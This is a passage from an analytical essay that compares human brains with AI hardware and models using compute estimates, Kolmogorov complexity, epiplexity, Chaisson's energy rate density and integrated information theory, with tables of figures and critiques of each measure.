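The more recent range of 180 to 320 trillion synapses, combined with Carlsmith's firing rates and estimates of computation per spike, narrows his synapse calculation to between 2 × 10¹³ and 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. The neuron studies suggest that more computation may be needed. Carlsmith used an early version of Beniaguev's work to calculate that a brain made of such networks might need 10²¹ FLOP/s. That is about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per neuron, ten thousand times the highest per-neuron figure in his main estimate. The network imitated a rat cell, and Aizenbud's results suggest that a human cell would need a larger one.

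The dispute is therefore mainly about how much of a neuron's behaviour matters. If the brain relies on the timing of each spike to the millisecond, the high figure could be right. If it averages over many noisy neurons, as much of it may, then imitating each one exactly is unnecessary and even 10¹³ could be too high. The range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ remains the best starting point, but a cautious comparison should also include 10²¹.

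### Chips measured in brains

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, takes the peak speed of an Nvidia H100 chip as 1,979 trillion operations per second, or about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, in its *AI Chip Users Documentation*. That speed is for 8-bit numbers, which are precise enough for most AI work. With 16-bit numbers, the chip runs about half as fast. Google's newer TPU v7 is about 2.3 times as fast as the H100, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*.

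Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 20 million H100s. Its *AI chips* page reports that total capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. At that pace, the stock reached some 30 million H100-equivalents by mid-2026, or 6 × 10²² FLOP/s, and is probably nearer 50 million now. *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* (Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, August 2026) gives a lower figure of about 20 million AI chips in data centres. Neither figure includes ordinary computers and phones.

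The table uses 30 million. It also includes the Colossus data centre as an example of one connected machine. Counting each of its 555,000 processors as an H100 gives 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP/s.

| If one brain needs | One TPU v7 equals | Colossus equals | The world's AI chips equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ FLOP/s (low) | 460 brains | 110 million brains | 6 billion brains |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s (middle) | 4.6 brains | 1.1 million brains | 60 million brains |
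| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (high) | 1/22 of a brain | 11,000 brains | 600,000 brains |
| 10²¹ FLOP/s (cautious limit) | 1/220,000 of a brain | 1 brain | 60 brains |

By this measure, Colossus probably already equals at least ten human brains. It would fall short only if matching one brain took more than about 10²⁰ FLOP/s, which Carlsmith's estimates make unlikely. All the world's AI chips together come close to matching the eight billion human brains only at the low estimate. At the middle estimate, they equal less than 1% of those brains.

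These comparisons measure only capacity, so a data centre would get the same score if all it did was multiply random numbers. Peak speed also overstates what a chip achieves, because the arithmetic units often wait for data from memory or from other chips. Epoch AI has built a separate index that accounts for memory and communication, but when it checked the index against the AI model Kimi K3, Nvidia's GB300 chip managed only about half the predicted output, according to the Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). That error is very small compared with the uncertainty about the brain.

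It matters more which system has to imitate the other. The table shows how much machinery could do a brain's work. A table of how many brains could do a machine's work would favour machines by an enormous margin, because all eight billion people, each doing one multiplication per second, would need almost three days to do what an H100 chip can do in one second. Carlsmith compares the problem to asking how many bricks are equivalent to a steel bridge. One can ask how many bricks would be enough for a bridge across the same river, but the answer doesn't make the steel bridge equal to that number of bricks.

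In *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information*, Hilbert and López (2011) estimated that all the world's general-purpose computers could carry out 6.4 × 10¹⁸ instructions per second in 2007. They described this as in the same ballpark as the maximum of 10¹⁷ nerve impulses that one human brain could handle each second. The AI chips of mid-2026 can do nearly ten thousand times as many operations per second as those computers, although these are 8-bit operations, which are often simpler than instructions on a general-purpose computer.

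Hilbert and López chose a high figure for the brain, with 10¹¹ neurons that each have 1,000 connections and fire 1,000 times per second, or 10¹⁷ nerve impulses per second. At Carlsmith's upper rate of one spike per second, the same calculation gives 10¹⁴, and the computers of 2007 would have matched 64,000 brains instead of 64. Such a large difference from one assumption is a good reason to distrust any exact date for when machines overtook the brain.

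### Simulated brains

Large brain simulations give a more direct idea of the computing hardware needed. Those with the most neurons model each one very simply. *Simulation and Assimilation of the Digital Human Brain* (2024), from a team led from Fudan University in Shanghai, describes a network with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, running on 14,012 graphics chips. Each neuron is a single point that adds up its inputs and fires when the total reaches a threshold. The network has as many neurons as a human brain but at most about a quarter of its synapses, and it ran at least 65 times slower than real time. The team adjusted it until its activity resembled brain scans, which is far short of making it think. In late 2025, researchers at the Jülich research centre in Germany said that their JUPITER supercomputer could hold a network of about 20 billion simple neurons and 100 trillion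 synapses, roughly the size of the human cortex.

A 2025 simulation has far fewer neurons but much more detail. Kuriyama and colleagues modelled a whole mouse cortex, with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. They divided every neuron into many segments, much as in the single-cell studies. Computing one second of activity took about 32 seconds. The model leaves out learning, the chemicals that change the behaviour of whole regions at once, and realistic input from the senses.

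Fugaku's speed is about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, so running the mouse cortex in real time would take around 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. Simulating 86 billion neurons at the same level of detail would take about 10²³ FLOP/s, more than all the AI chips in the table provide. That is a hundred million times Carlsmith's middle estimate, though the figure is rough because supercomputers run such simulations well below their rated speed and Fugaku's rating is for more precise arithmetic. Copying the biology of a human brain in this much detail would still be out of reach in 2026, but matching its performance may take no more hardware than a single chip.

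## Description length and organised structure

A count of parts and links includes every one of a data centre's identical chips. Repeated chips add little to measures based on description length, because "the same chip again, 555,000 times" is a short description.

The standard measure of this kind is Kolmogorov complexity, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin developed independently in the 1960s. An object's Kolmogorov complexity, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints an exact description of the object and then stops.

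### The shortest program

Strings of a million binary digits can have very different description lengths. If a string repeats 01 half a million times, a program of a few dozen characters (a few hundred bits) can print it. The first million binary digits of pi look patternless, but a program of a few hundred characters (a few thousand bits) can calculate them. If a string records a million coin flips, the shortest program for it almost certainly has to contain the whole string, so its description length is about a million bits.

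The coin flips score so high because short programs are scarce. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits. Each program prints at most one string, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that changing the programming language changes the score, K, by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever the object. This is because a program in the old language still works in the new one if a translator comes first. A million-bit translator would matter a great deal for a short string but hardly at all for a brain.

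No program can calculate K for every string. If one could, a slightly longer program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first whose K was greater than the longer program's own length. That program would then be a description of the string shorter than K, which is impossible because K is the length of the shortest description.

In practice, people can only bound K from above, by compressing an object and adding the length of the program that unpacks it. Chaitin proved in 1974 that for any consistent system of axioms there is a limit that it cannot prove any particular string's K exceeds. Finzi and colleagues put this limit at no more than a few thousand bits in typical cases. So even if a machine becomes thousands of times as complex as a brain by this measure, nobody will be able to prove it. All figures for brains and AI models are lengths of descriptions that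 people know how to write, and someone may find shorter ones.

The measure's best-known fault is that random noise scores highest. A million coin flips score higher than a million bits of Shakespeare, because spelling and grammar make Shakespeare's text compressible.

### The brain and the genome

Describing every molecule in a brain exactly would take more than 10²⁶ bits, most of them for water. A list of the synapses, with the strength of each and the neurons it joins, is more useful.

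Grandpierre (2012), in *Fundamental Complexity Measures of Life*, assumes one bit per synapse and estimates 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ bits for the whole brain. His upper figure requires 10¹³ neurons, about a hundred times more than the brain has. One bit per synapse may also be too little. In 2015, a team led from the Salk Institute compared pairs of synapses in a rat's brain that had shared the same history of signals, and could distinguish about 26 sizes. Specifying one of 26 sizes takes 4.7 bits. Describing the strengths of the human brain's 180 to 320 trillion synapses would therefore take between 2 × 10¹⁴ bits, at one bit each, and 1.5 × 10¹⁵ bits, at 4.7 bits each.

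Recording which neurons the synapses join takes more bits than recording the synapses' strengths. If any neuron could connect to any other, the wiring would take about 26 bits per synapse. If each neuron could connect only to its nearest million, it would take about 10. Strengths and wiring together take between 2 × 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁶ bits.

The human genome has about three billion chemical letters of four kinds, so it takes at most 6 × 10⁹ bits to describe, far fewer than the figure for the brain. Grandpierre uses a figure of about 10⁹ bits from the biologist John Maynard Smith. He finds it paradoxical that the instructions for a whole body could be a million times shorter than a description of the brain alone. He answers that the two figures belong to different levels of complexity. The genome controls chemical reactions inside cells, and he estimates that at least 2 × 10²¹ of these happen in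 the body each second, while the brain's figure covers only the network of neurons. This does not explain where the extra bits come from. If the genome and the rules of growth were enough to determine every synapse, together they would be a short description of the brain, and its K would be small.

The genome does not determine every synapse, and experience and chance supply the rest. Experience could supply a great deal. Each eye sends the brain roughly ten million bits per second, so twenty years of waking life bring in several times 10¹⁵ bits. Most of this is repetitive, and most leaves no trace. Grandpierre calculates that a person consciously takes in fewer than 100 bits per second and fewer than 10¹¹ bits in a lifetime. Unconscious learning, such as learning to see or walk, must add to this, but nobody knows how much.

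Chance probably accounts for more of the total description length. The genome can specify that cells of one type should connect to nearby cells of another type, but which of the thousands of suitable neighbours a growing fibre reaches first depends partly on the random motion of molecules. Genetically identical worms raised in the same conditions differ in some of their connections, and so do the brains of identical twins. A young child's cortex also has more synapses than an adult's, although the child has had little time to learn. Learning then removes many synapses and adjusts others.

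If this is right, much of the brain's description length comes from accidents of growth. Many other wirings would have served the same person equally well, just as a forest would work equally well with its trees in slightly different places.

### A trained AI model

Engineers can bound an AI model's complexity in two ways. The first is to treat the model as the output of a program. Anyone with the training code, the training data and a record of every random choice can rerun the training and get the same file, so K for the model is at most the combined length of all three. This works only if repeating the calculation gives exactly the same result. On ordinary systems it may not, because chips can add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its software to avoid this, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training that is reproducible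 down to the last bit.

DeepSeek trained its V4-Pro model, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, on 33 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). A good language model can compress ordinary text to about 3 bits per token, so the data would take about 10¹⁴ bits to record. The code should take less than 10⁹ bits. The random choices add almost nothing if the software generates them from a short starting number, or seed. If real coin flips had set the starting value of every parameter, at 16 bits each, recording those values would take another 2.6 × 10¹³ bits. Later stages of training add data, but the text from the first stage accounts for most of the total.

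This bound is weak because the finished model is much smaller than its training data. DeepSeek stores most of V4-Pro's parameters in 4 bits each, so the model file takes about 6.4 × 10¹² bits, while the training data is about sixteen times as large.

The second bound depends on how much information a parameter can hold. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured this in *How much do language models memorize?* They trained small language models, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on strings of random tokens. Random strings have no patterns to learn, so a model can only memorise them, and the researchers knew how many bits each set of strings contained. After training, they calculated how many fewer bits it would take to write down the strings using the model, and counted this saving as the amount memorised. As they added more strings, the saving rose and then levelled off at about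 3.6 bits per parameter.

When Morris and colleagues doubled the precision of each parameter from 16 to 32 bits, capacity rose only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so the limit does not come simply from the number of bits used to store each one. They describe their figure as a lower bound on capacity, since training may not find the best way to store the strings. It is therefore an estimate of what a model holds, and the only strict upper bound is the length of the file.

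Other experiments give different figures. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, uses a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only 0.78 bits per parameter in small models that memorised random labels. All of these capacity measurements come from models far smaller than V4-Pro, which has 80,000 times as many parameters as the largest model Morris and colleagues used for theirs.

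Kimi K3 is larger than V4-Pro, with 2.8 trillion parameters according to Moonshot's website (Kimi, 2026). Its successor is the same size, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Both models use only a small part of their parameters for any one token, but the total is the right measure here because Li found that it predicts a model's factual knowledge better than the number used per token does.

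| Object | What the description covers | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Human genome | All its letters | 6 × 10⁹ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Parameters, at 3.6 bits each | 5.8 × 10¹² |
| Kimi K3 | Parameters, at 3.6 bits each | 1.0 × 10¹³ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Code, training data and random choices | about 10¹⁴ |
| Human brain | Synapse strengths only | 2 × 10¹⁴ to 1.5 × 10¹⁵ |
| Human brain | Synapse strengths and wiring | 2 × 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ |

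Counting only connection strengths, the brain scores about 20 to 150 times as high as Kimi K3. A synapse and a parameter seem to hold similar amounts of information, so most of this lead comes from the brain having more synapses than K3 has parameters. Counting wiring as well increases the lead to between 200 and 1,000 times, because a model's wiring follows a regular plan that takes few bits to describe. Some unpublished models may be larger than K3. Li estimates their sizes by asking them obscure factual questions, and several come out above the largest open model, but his estimates can be wrong by a factor of three in either direction.

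A data centre's score depends on what its memory contains. If each of Colossus's 555,000 processors had 80 gigabytes of memory and held different data, the total would be 3.6 × 10¹⁷ bits, at least 36 times the brain's score. If they all held copies of one model, the total would be little more than that model's score. About forty large hard drives can hold 10¹⁶ bits, enough to match the brain's score if they are filled with random data, and cloud companies already store more than a thousand times that amount. Taken literally, this measure means that Kelly's forecast of machines thousands of times more complex than a mind has already come true, but in a way that few people would find interesting.

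A model could also become much more capable while its Kolmogorov complexity stayed the same or even fell. Li distinguishes facts from skills. A fact such as the year a university was founded cannot be worked out from anything else, and picking it out of about 500 plausible years takes 9 bits. A skill such as arithmetic is a procedure, and a better procedure may be shorter. On reasoning tests, small models now match much larger ones from a few years ago. But when Li tested 100 models with known release dates on obscure facts, newer models did no better for their size than older ones.

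### Machines that redesign themselves

A deterministic program, meaning one that makes no random choices, cannot print anything much more complex than itself and its input. Let f be the program, x its input and f(x) its output. Take the shortest description of f and the shortest description of x, and add a brief instruction to run the first on the second. The result is a program that prints f(x), so the shortest program for f(x) can be no longer:

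K(f(x)) ≤ K(f) + K(x) + c

The constant c is the length of the added instruction.

Suppose a machine redesigns itself a billion times, each version designing the next, with no outside input and no real randomness. Anyone with a description of the first version could recover the last by running the same process. The number one billion takes about 40 bits to write in a form that a program can read, so the machine's Kolmogorov complexity would rise by a few dozen bits at most, plus a constant.

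The machine also could not get around the limit by trying every possible design. A short program can print all designs of up to a trillion bits, and nearly all of them are extremely complex. But specifying one of them generally takes about as many bits as the design itself. If a short rule can pick it out, such as "the first design that passes this test", the rule and the program together are a short description of the design, so it is not complex in Kolmogorov's sense.

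This limit would hardly restrain a real machine, because real machines receive data. To go from 10¹³ to 10¹⁶ bits, a machine would have to take in and keep about 10¹⁶ bits that it could not have calculated for itself. A 100-gigabit-per-second connection can deliver that many in just over a day. A device that generates random numbers from physical noise could also supply the bits, although they would be useless. The limit is separate from the mathematician John von Neumann's idea of a threshold above which machines can build others more complicated than themselves.

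The limit also doesn't restrict what a sealed machine could learn to do. Finzi and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. It started with only the rules and a learning method, both of which are short, and used no human games, yet it came to play better than any person. Its trained network takes up megabytes, but by the inequality it is hardly more complex than the code that produced it, provided that its random choices came from a seed. The thousands of hours of calculation on Google's AI chips don't add to the network's complexity, because Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program runs. A machine that redesigned itself in isolation might likewise become far more capable while its Kolmogorov complexity barely changed.

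### Legg's theorem

There is one proven link between description length and general ability, from Shane Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006). Legg considers endless sequences of binary digits that some program can generate, and defines the complexity of a sequence as the length of the shortest program that generates it. A predictor is a program that reads the sequence so far and guesses the next digit. It learns a sequence if, from some point on, every guess is right. It may use unlimited time and memory.

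The theorem states that if a predictor p can learn every computable sequence of complexity at most n, then

K(p) > n − c

where c is a constant that depends neither on n nor on the predictor. Legg also shows that predictors only slightly more complex than this exist. The simplest one that can learn all these sequences therefore has a complexity of roughly n.

The proof takes any predictor and constructs a sequence in which each digit is the opposite of the predictor's guess, so the predictor gets every digit wrong. Generating this sequence takes only a few more lines of code than the predictor itself, to run the predictor and reverse each guess. The sequence is therefore at most slightly more complex than the predictor. It follows that every simple predictor fails on at least one simple sequence, and that a predictor that succeeds on every sequence of complexity below n must itself have a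 complexity of about n or more.

The theorem applies only to predictors that can learn every sequence up to some complexity. A simple predictor can still learn many sequences that are far more complex than itself. For example, one that always guesses 0 will learn any sequence that starts with a trillion coin flips and continues with zeros. Complexity also doesn't guarantee ability, because a predictor can contain any amount of useless code.

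Another result in the same paper makes the theorem less important in practice. Suppose that some program can generate a sequence fast enough that, from some point on, the nth digit always appears within 2ⁿ steps. Legg proves that one short, fixed predictor can learn all such sequences. The sequences that require a complex predictor therefore take too long to generate for people or machines ever to encounter them. By the 300th digit, 2ⁿ is already far greater than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

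The short predictor is useless in practice, however, because after reading 100 digits it runs every program of up to 100 bits for 2¹⁰¹ steps each. Machines with limited time may well need longer programs to predict equally well, and Legg argues that his theorem carries over to measures of complexity that include time. The theorem shows only that any machine with this extreme kind of generality would have to be complex. It does not show that future machines will be complex, or how complex a machine must be to outperform people.

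Legg also reaches a result similar to Chaitin's. Above some value of n, which he expects to be around 1,000, no one can prove that a particular predictor learns every sequence up to complexity n, even when it does. He concludes that people will have to develop very general predictors mainly by experiment.

### Separating structure from noise

Several researchers have tried to measure complexity by description length while giving noise a low score. Their proposals all separate an object's structure from its random details, but differ in what counts as structure.

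Gell-Mann and Lloyd's effective complexity splits an object's description into two parts. The first part describes a set of similar objects, and the second picks out the actual object from that set. The two parts together should be about as short as possible, and the length of the first is the effective complexity. A million coin flips have low effective complexity because the set is all strings of a million digits, which takes very few bits to describe. The string 01 repeated half a million times also has low effective complexity, because the set contains only that string and its description is short. A novel has higher effective complexity than either, because the texts in its set share a language, a plot and a cast of characters, which take many bits to describe.

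The main objection to effective complexity is that somebody has to decide which regularities matter. Gell-Mann accepted this as unavoidable. A brain's effective complexity is about 10¹¹ bits if only the genome and a lifetime's conscious learning count as structure, but it could be 10¹⁶ if the exact position and strength of every synapse matter. The true figure is probably in between. Unconscious learning must count for something, which raises the lower estimate. Some synapses in a mouse's cortex also appear and vanish within weeks while the animal keeps its skills, which suggests that the higher estimate includes detail that doesn't matter.

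Sophistication, which Moshe Koppel proposed in 1988, is a measure that doesn't require an observer to choose which patterns are interesting. In Finzi and colleagues' version, the sophistication of a string is the complexity of the simplest set in which the string is a typical member. A string is typical of a set if, given the set, describing the string takes nearly as many bits as describing a member chosen at random. Someone still has to choose how much "nearly" allows. Coin flips again score close to zero, because they are typical of the set of all strings of their length.

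Finzi and colleagues test sophistication on the mixing of two fluids. Cream spreading through coffee forms complicated swirls, but unlimited computing power would be enough to reproduce them from the laws of motion and a suitable starting state, so the swirls may have very low sophistication. Similarly, an encrypted message looks like pure noise to anyone without the key, but its sophistication doesn't depend on how hard the key is to find. Chaitin's limit also applies to sophistication, so nobody can prove that a particular string scores above a few thousand bits, far less than the terabytes that the largest AI models take up.

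Logical depth, which the physicist Charles Bennett introduced in 1988, measures a program's running time instead of its length. It is the number of steps that a nearly shortest program takes to produce an object. Repeated digits are shallow because printing them is quick, and so are coin flips, because the shortest program just copies them out. AlphaZero's network appears to be deep because its shortest known description is the code that trained it, which takes thousands of chip-hours to run. Logical depth matches the common intuition that complex things have long histories.

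DeepSeek-V4-Pro shows how fragile such a score is. Its training took around 10²⁵ operations, but its shortest known description is the file itself, which is quick to copy. The model could still be deep if there is a much shorter program that would take a very long time to produce it, but nobody knows of one. Depth can also be high for something that looks like noise. If a simple rule scrambles a row of digits for a trillion steps, there may be no faster program that produces the same result, which would make the result deep even though no observer could find any use for it.

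### Epiplexity

The most recent proposal makes the observer part of the definition. Epiplexity, which Finzi and colleagues introduced in 2026, is the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can find in data. First, set a limit on computing time. Then consider every program that keeps within the limit and assigns a probability to each possible version of the data. Probabilities can be used for compression, because a version with probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits to write down. The best program, P, is the one that minimises

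length of P + average of log₂(1/P(data))

The first term is the epiplexity and the second is the remaining noise. For coin flips, the best program just assigns every string the same probability, so the epiplexity is tiny and the noise is as large as possible.

Their main test uses cellular automata, which are rows of cells that each hold 0 or 1. At every step, each cell's next value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. There are only 256 possible rules, so each takes 8 bits to specify. The researchers gave language models a random row of 64 cells and trained them to predict the row after 48 steps.

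Under rule 15, the models soon predicted the result perfectly, so there was little left to learn. Under rule 30, they made no progress, so the result was pure noise to them. Under rule 54, they improved slowly throughout training, because its patterns are complicated but partly predictable. Rule 54 therefore had by far the highest epiplexity, although all three rules are equally short. In another experiment, which used the same computing budget for each kind of data, ordinary text had more epiplexity than chess games, and small images had the least. More than 99% of the information in the images was noise, such as the exact shade of each pixel.

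Epiplexity can also be estimated for large AI models. Early in training, a model predicts its data badly, so each piece takes more bits to encode than it does by the end. Adding up the differences gives a rough figure for how much the model has absorbed. Finzi and colleagues derive a formula for this from how quickly models improve with more data. With the constants that DeepMind published for text in 2022, the formula gives about 10¹² bits for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 33 trillion training tokens. That is roughly 1% of the compressed data and a sixth of the length of the model's file. The real figure may be several times lower, because in Finzi and colleagues' tests this method usually gave higher results than a more rigorous one.

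An obvious objection is that the boundary between structure and noise depends on the observer's computing power. In one experiment with rule 54, models with little computing power had to learn many separate facts about the patterns that form and collide. Above a certain level of computing power, a model of another design could apply the rule step by step, which took a much shorter program, and the measured epiplexity dropped abruptly. Finzi and colleagues regard such drops as unusual and expect more computing power to reveal more structure in most natural data. Even so, people and a far more powerful machine could reach different estimates of the same brain's complexity.

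A fair comparison would use the same observer for brains and machines, but nobody has estimated the epiplexity of a brain. For now, the figure of 10¹² bits for a large AI model can only be compared with the low and high estimates of the brain's effective complexity. It is about ten times the low estimate and a ten-thousandth of the high one. A better synapse count would hardly narrow that range. Finding out how much of a brain's wiring could change before the person's memories or abilities changed would help much more.

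## Energy flow and integration, two measures that disagree

Description length is hard to apply to a brain, because nobody has settled which of its details matter. The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson avoids that problem by measuring energy instead of information. In *Energy Flows in Low-entropy Complex Systems* (2015), he proposes energy rate density, the energy that passes through a system per second and per unit of mass:

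energy rate density = power ÷ mass

Chaisson measures energy flow in watts per kilogram (W/kg). He reasons that anything ordered falls apart without a supply of energy. A star collapses without fusion, and a person dies without food. A more intricate or more active system should therefore need more energy for its mass. He divides by mass because total energy flow would rank any star far above any flower. The Sun gives off 4 × 10²⁶ watts but has a mass of 2 × 10³⁰ kilograms, so it scores only 0.0002 W/kg.

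A human brain uses about 20 watts and weighs about 1.35 kilograms, which works out to about 15 W/kg. The table compares this with other values from Chaisson's *The Natural Science Underlying Big History* (2014) and its sequel, *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society* (2014).

| System | W/kg | Compared with the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Milky Way | 0.00001 | 1/1,500,000 |
| Sun | 0.0002 | 1/75,000 |
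| Plants | 0.1 to 1 | 1/150 to 1/15 |
| Human body | 2 | 1/7 |
| Bird in flight | 9 | 0.6 times |
| Human brain | 15 | 1 |
| ENIAC computer, 1940s | 6 | 0.4 times |
| Cray-1 supercomputer, 1970s | 32 | 2 times |
| MacBook laptop | 28 | 2 times |
| Human society | 50 | 3 times |
| Car, while driving | 100 | 7 times |
| Boeing 747 | 2,700 | 180 times |
| F-35 fighter jet | 8,200 | 550 times |

The measure ranks natural systems in roughly the order most people would expect, which is the best evidence for it. *A Singular Universe of Many Singularities* (Chaisson, 2012) concludes that some machines are already more complex than the brains that created them, but does not claim that they are more intelligent.

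By his figures, machines passed the brain long before computers existed. The Daimler petrol engine of 1899 had a power density of 22 W/kg. The Liberty aircraft engines of the First World War reached 750 W/kg, fifty times the brain's figure, so machines had passed the tenfold mark by 1918.

### Hair dryers and efficient chips

A typical hair dryer draws about 1,500 watts and weighs about half a kilogram. It scores 3,000 W/kg, which is 200 times the brain's score and slightly more than a Boeing 747's. It has a heating wire, a fan, a motor and a switch, and it scores so high because it is designed to turn a lot of electricity into heat.

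Computers show the opposite fault, because their scores fall when engineers make them more efficient. An Nvidia server with eight H100 chips draws up to about 10 kilowatts and weighs about 130 kilograms, so it scores 78 W/kg, five times the brain's score. If a new server of the same weight did the same work on a tenth of the power, it would score 7.8, about half the brain's score. Adding electric heaters to use the saved power would restore the old score, even though the server would do no more computing.

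Chaisson's own figures show something similar. He says the MacBook virtually equals early supercomputers in capability, but it scores slightly lower than the Cray-1. A desktop computer from 1990 scores only 20. He points out that miniaturisation has usually outweighed savings in power, because engineers pack more transistors into each kilogram. This explains why scores have tended to rise, but not why a computer that saves power should count as simpler.

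Solis (2023), in *Reexamining “Free Energy Rate Density” as a Complexity Metric*, attributes part of the problem to a mismatch between Chaisson's theory and his calculations. The theory concerns free energy, which can do useful work, but the calculations mostly use total energy, which includes waste heat. Correcting this would be difficult because someone would have to decide how much of a city's or a computer's energy does useful work.

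The score also depends heavily on what counts as part of the system. Solis cites an earlier book in which Chaisson gave Intel's Pentium II chip a score of 10¹¹ ergs per second per gram, or ten million W/kg. That seems too high, because a chip drawing 30 watts would have to weigh 3 milligrams. A more realistic weight of a fifth of a gram gives 150,000 W/kg, which is still thousands of times the score of the desktop computer around it.

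To score human society, Chaisson divides the world's power use by the mass of its people, leaving out buildings, roads and vehicles. In 2020 a team at the Weizmann Institute in Israel estimated that everything people have built weighs about a trillion tonnes. Including that mass would cut society's score from 50 W/kg to about 0.02 W/kg, below a plant's.

### Is it a better measure for broad classes?

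Chaisson argues that no single value fits a particular bird or gadget, that each type of system has a range of values, and that the general rise over 14 billion years matters more than the exceptions. This is a fair defence of the measure as a summary of cosmic history, because a star's value is thousands of times lower than an animal's and no reasonable correction would reverse their order.

The defence works less well for living things. Solis lists Chaisson's values for bacteria, which run from about 0.0001 W/kg in species that live where food is scarce to 1,000 W/kg in *Azotobacter*, a common soil bacterium. Bacteria alone therefore span a factor of ten million, from below the Sun's value to well above the brain's. Differences between organs are also hard to explain. Chaisson allots 15 watts to the human heart, which weighs about 300 grams, so it scores about 50 W/kg, over three times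 the brain's value. He accepts that hearts and brains may be similarly complex, since people cannot live without either, but an organ can be necessary without being as complex as the brain.

Chaisson also argues that a vacuum cleaner need not be less complex than a brain, since nobody can clean a carpet with a brain. By the same reasoning, a hammer would be more complex than a brain because it is better at driving nails. Chaisson does exclude simple tools such as can openers, which have no steady flow of energy. But an electric can opener that weighs a kilogram and draws 50 watts would rank above the brain on his measure whenever it was running.

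Solis's most serious objection is that Chaisson's argument is circular. Chaisson does not check his rankings against another measure of complexity, so when a computer chip outranks a brain, he can treat the result as a discovery instead of an error. Solis also argues that cars, aircraft and chips are not complex systems, because they do not organise themselves or surprise their designers. This is less convincing for computers that run AI models, because the models' behaviour often surprises the people who trained them.

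The forecast compares one kind of machine with one organ. Chaisson defends his measure by giving up such narrow comparisons, so it provides little support for the claim that machines have already overtaken the brain.

### Neural complexity

Energy rate density also ignores how a system's parts affect one another. In 1994 the neuroscientists Giulio Tononi, Olaf Sporns and Gerald Edelman proposed a measure called neural complexity, which is based on those relationships. Brain regions do different jobs but also work together, so they designed the measure to be high only when a system's parts are both varied and connected.

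To calculate it, divide the system's units into two groups and work out how many bits the state of one group reveals about the state of the other. This quantity is the mutual information. Repeat this for every possible division, take the average for each size of the smaller group, and add the averages together:

neural complexity = sum, for k = 1 up to half the units, of the average mutual information between k units and the rest

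Take four units, each of which is on half the time.

| How the four units behave | One unit against three | Two against two | Neural complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| All always the same | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| Mixed | 1 bit | 1.67 bits | 2.67 bits |

In the mixed case, the first two units are random, the third is on when exactly one of those two is on, and the fourth copies the first. This network scores highest because its units depend on each other without all doing the same thing. The first row resembles a gas and the second resembles a crystal, so neural complexity does not wrongly rank pure noise highest.

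Neural complexity measures correlation, not influence, which is a weakness. Two hard drives that hold copies of the same random file have a great deal of mutual information, even if nothing has ever passed between them. A conventional computer that accurately simulates a brain has the same neural complexity as that brain, because the simulated neurons switch on and off in the same patterns as the real ones.

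### Integrated information

Tononi later developed integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness based on causes instead of correlations. Its supporters interpret a system's integrated information as the amount of consciousness it has. Someone who doubts that interpretation can still use integrated information to measure how far the system works as a whole.

A simplified version of the calculation puts the units in every possible state and records what each unit does next. It then divides the units into two groups, cuts every link that runs from the first group to the second, and feeds random signals into the cut ends. The loss is the number of bits of information about the system's next state that its present state no longer provides. The calculation repeats this for every division, in both directions. The score is the smallest loss, because the weakest connection between two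 groups limits how integrated the whole system is.

Suppose three units form a chain in which B copies A, C copies B, and A takes its value from outside. No link runs back from B or C to A, so a cut in that direction loses no information, and the chain's integration score is 0. Adding one link, which makes A copy C, turns the chain into a ring. Every possible cut now breaks one link and loses 1 bit, so the integration score rises to 1.

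Adding a fourth unit, D, shows how the theory sets a system's boundary. If D copies C but sends nothing back, the four units together score 0, because cutting the links from D to the others changes nothing. The ring alone still scores 1. When possible systems overlap, the theory selects the one with the highest score, which here is the ring without D. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) calls such a system a "complex". The full calculation also measures how well the present state specifies its causes, and includes several further steps.

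Supporters of the theory cite the cerebellum as evidence. It has most of the brain's neurons, but people born without one are still conscious. Its circuits work largely in parallel and exchange little information, so the theory predicts a low score for it, whereas a neuron count would rank it above the cortex.

### Why a computer scores near zero

Conventional computers have many loops, so some of their parts score above zero. Tononi and Koch still expect the whole machine to score very low. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* explains that what each transistor does next depends on only a tiny part of the rest of the machine. At any moment, a processor changes a few stored values while most of the memory stays the same. The machine therefore has many places where a cut would do little damage.

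Running a different program does not change the result, because a program alters the values in the memory but not the wiring. The result would also be the same for a perfect simulation of a human brain. The simulated neurons may affect each other as real neurons do, but the theory's measure applies to the physical parts that run the simulation.

In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) tested this argument on systems small enough to analyse. They designed a basic computer out of simple on-off units and had it simulate another small network, so that the two were functionally equivalent. The simulated network was integrated, but the computer broke up into small, separate systems, whatever it was simulating. They conclude that a computer could reproduce everything a person does without having the person's experience.

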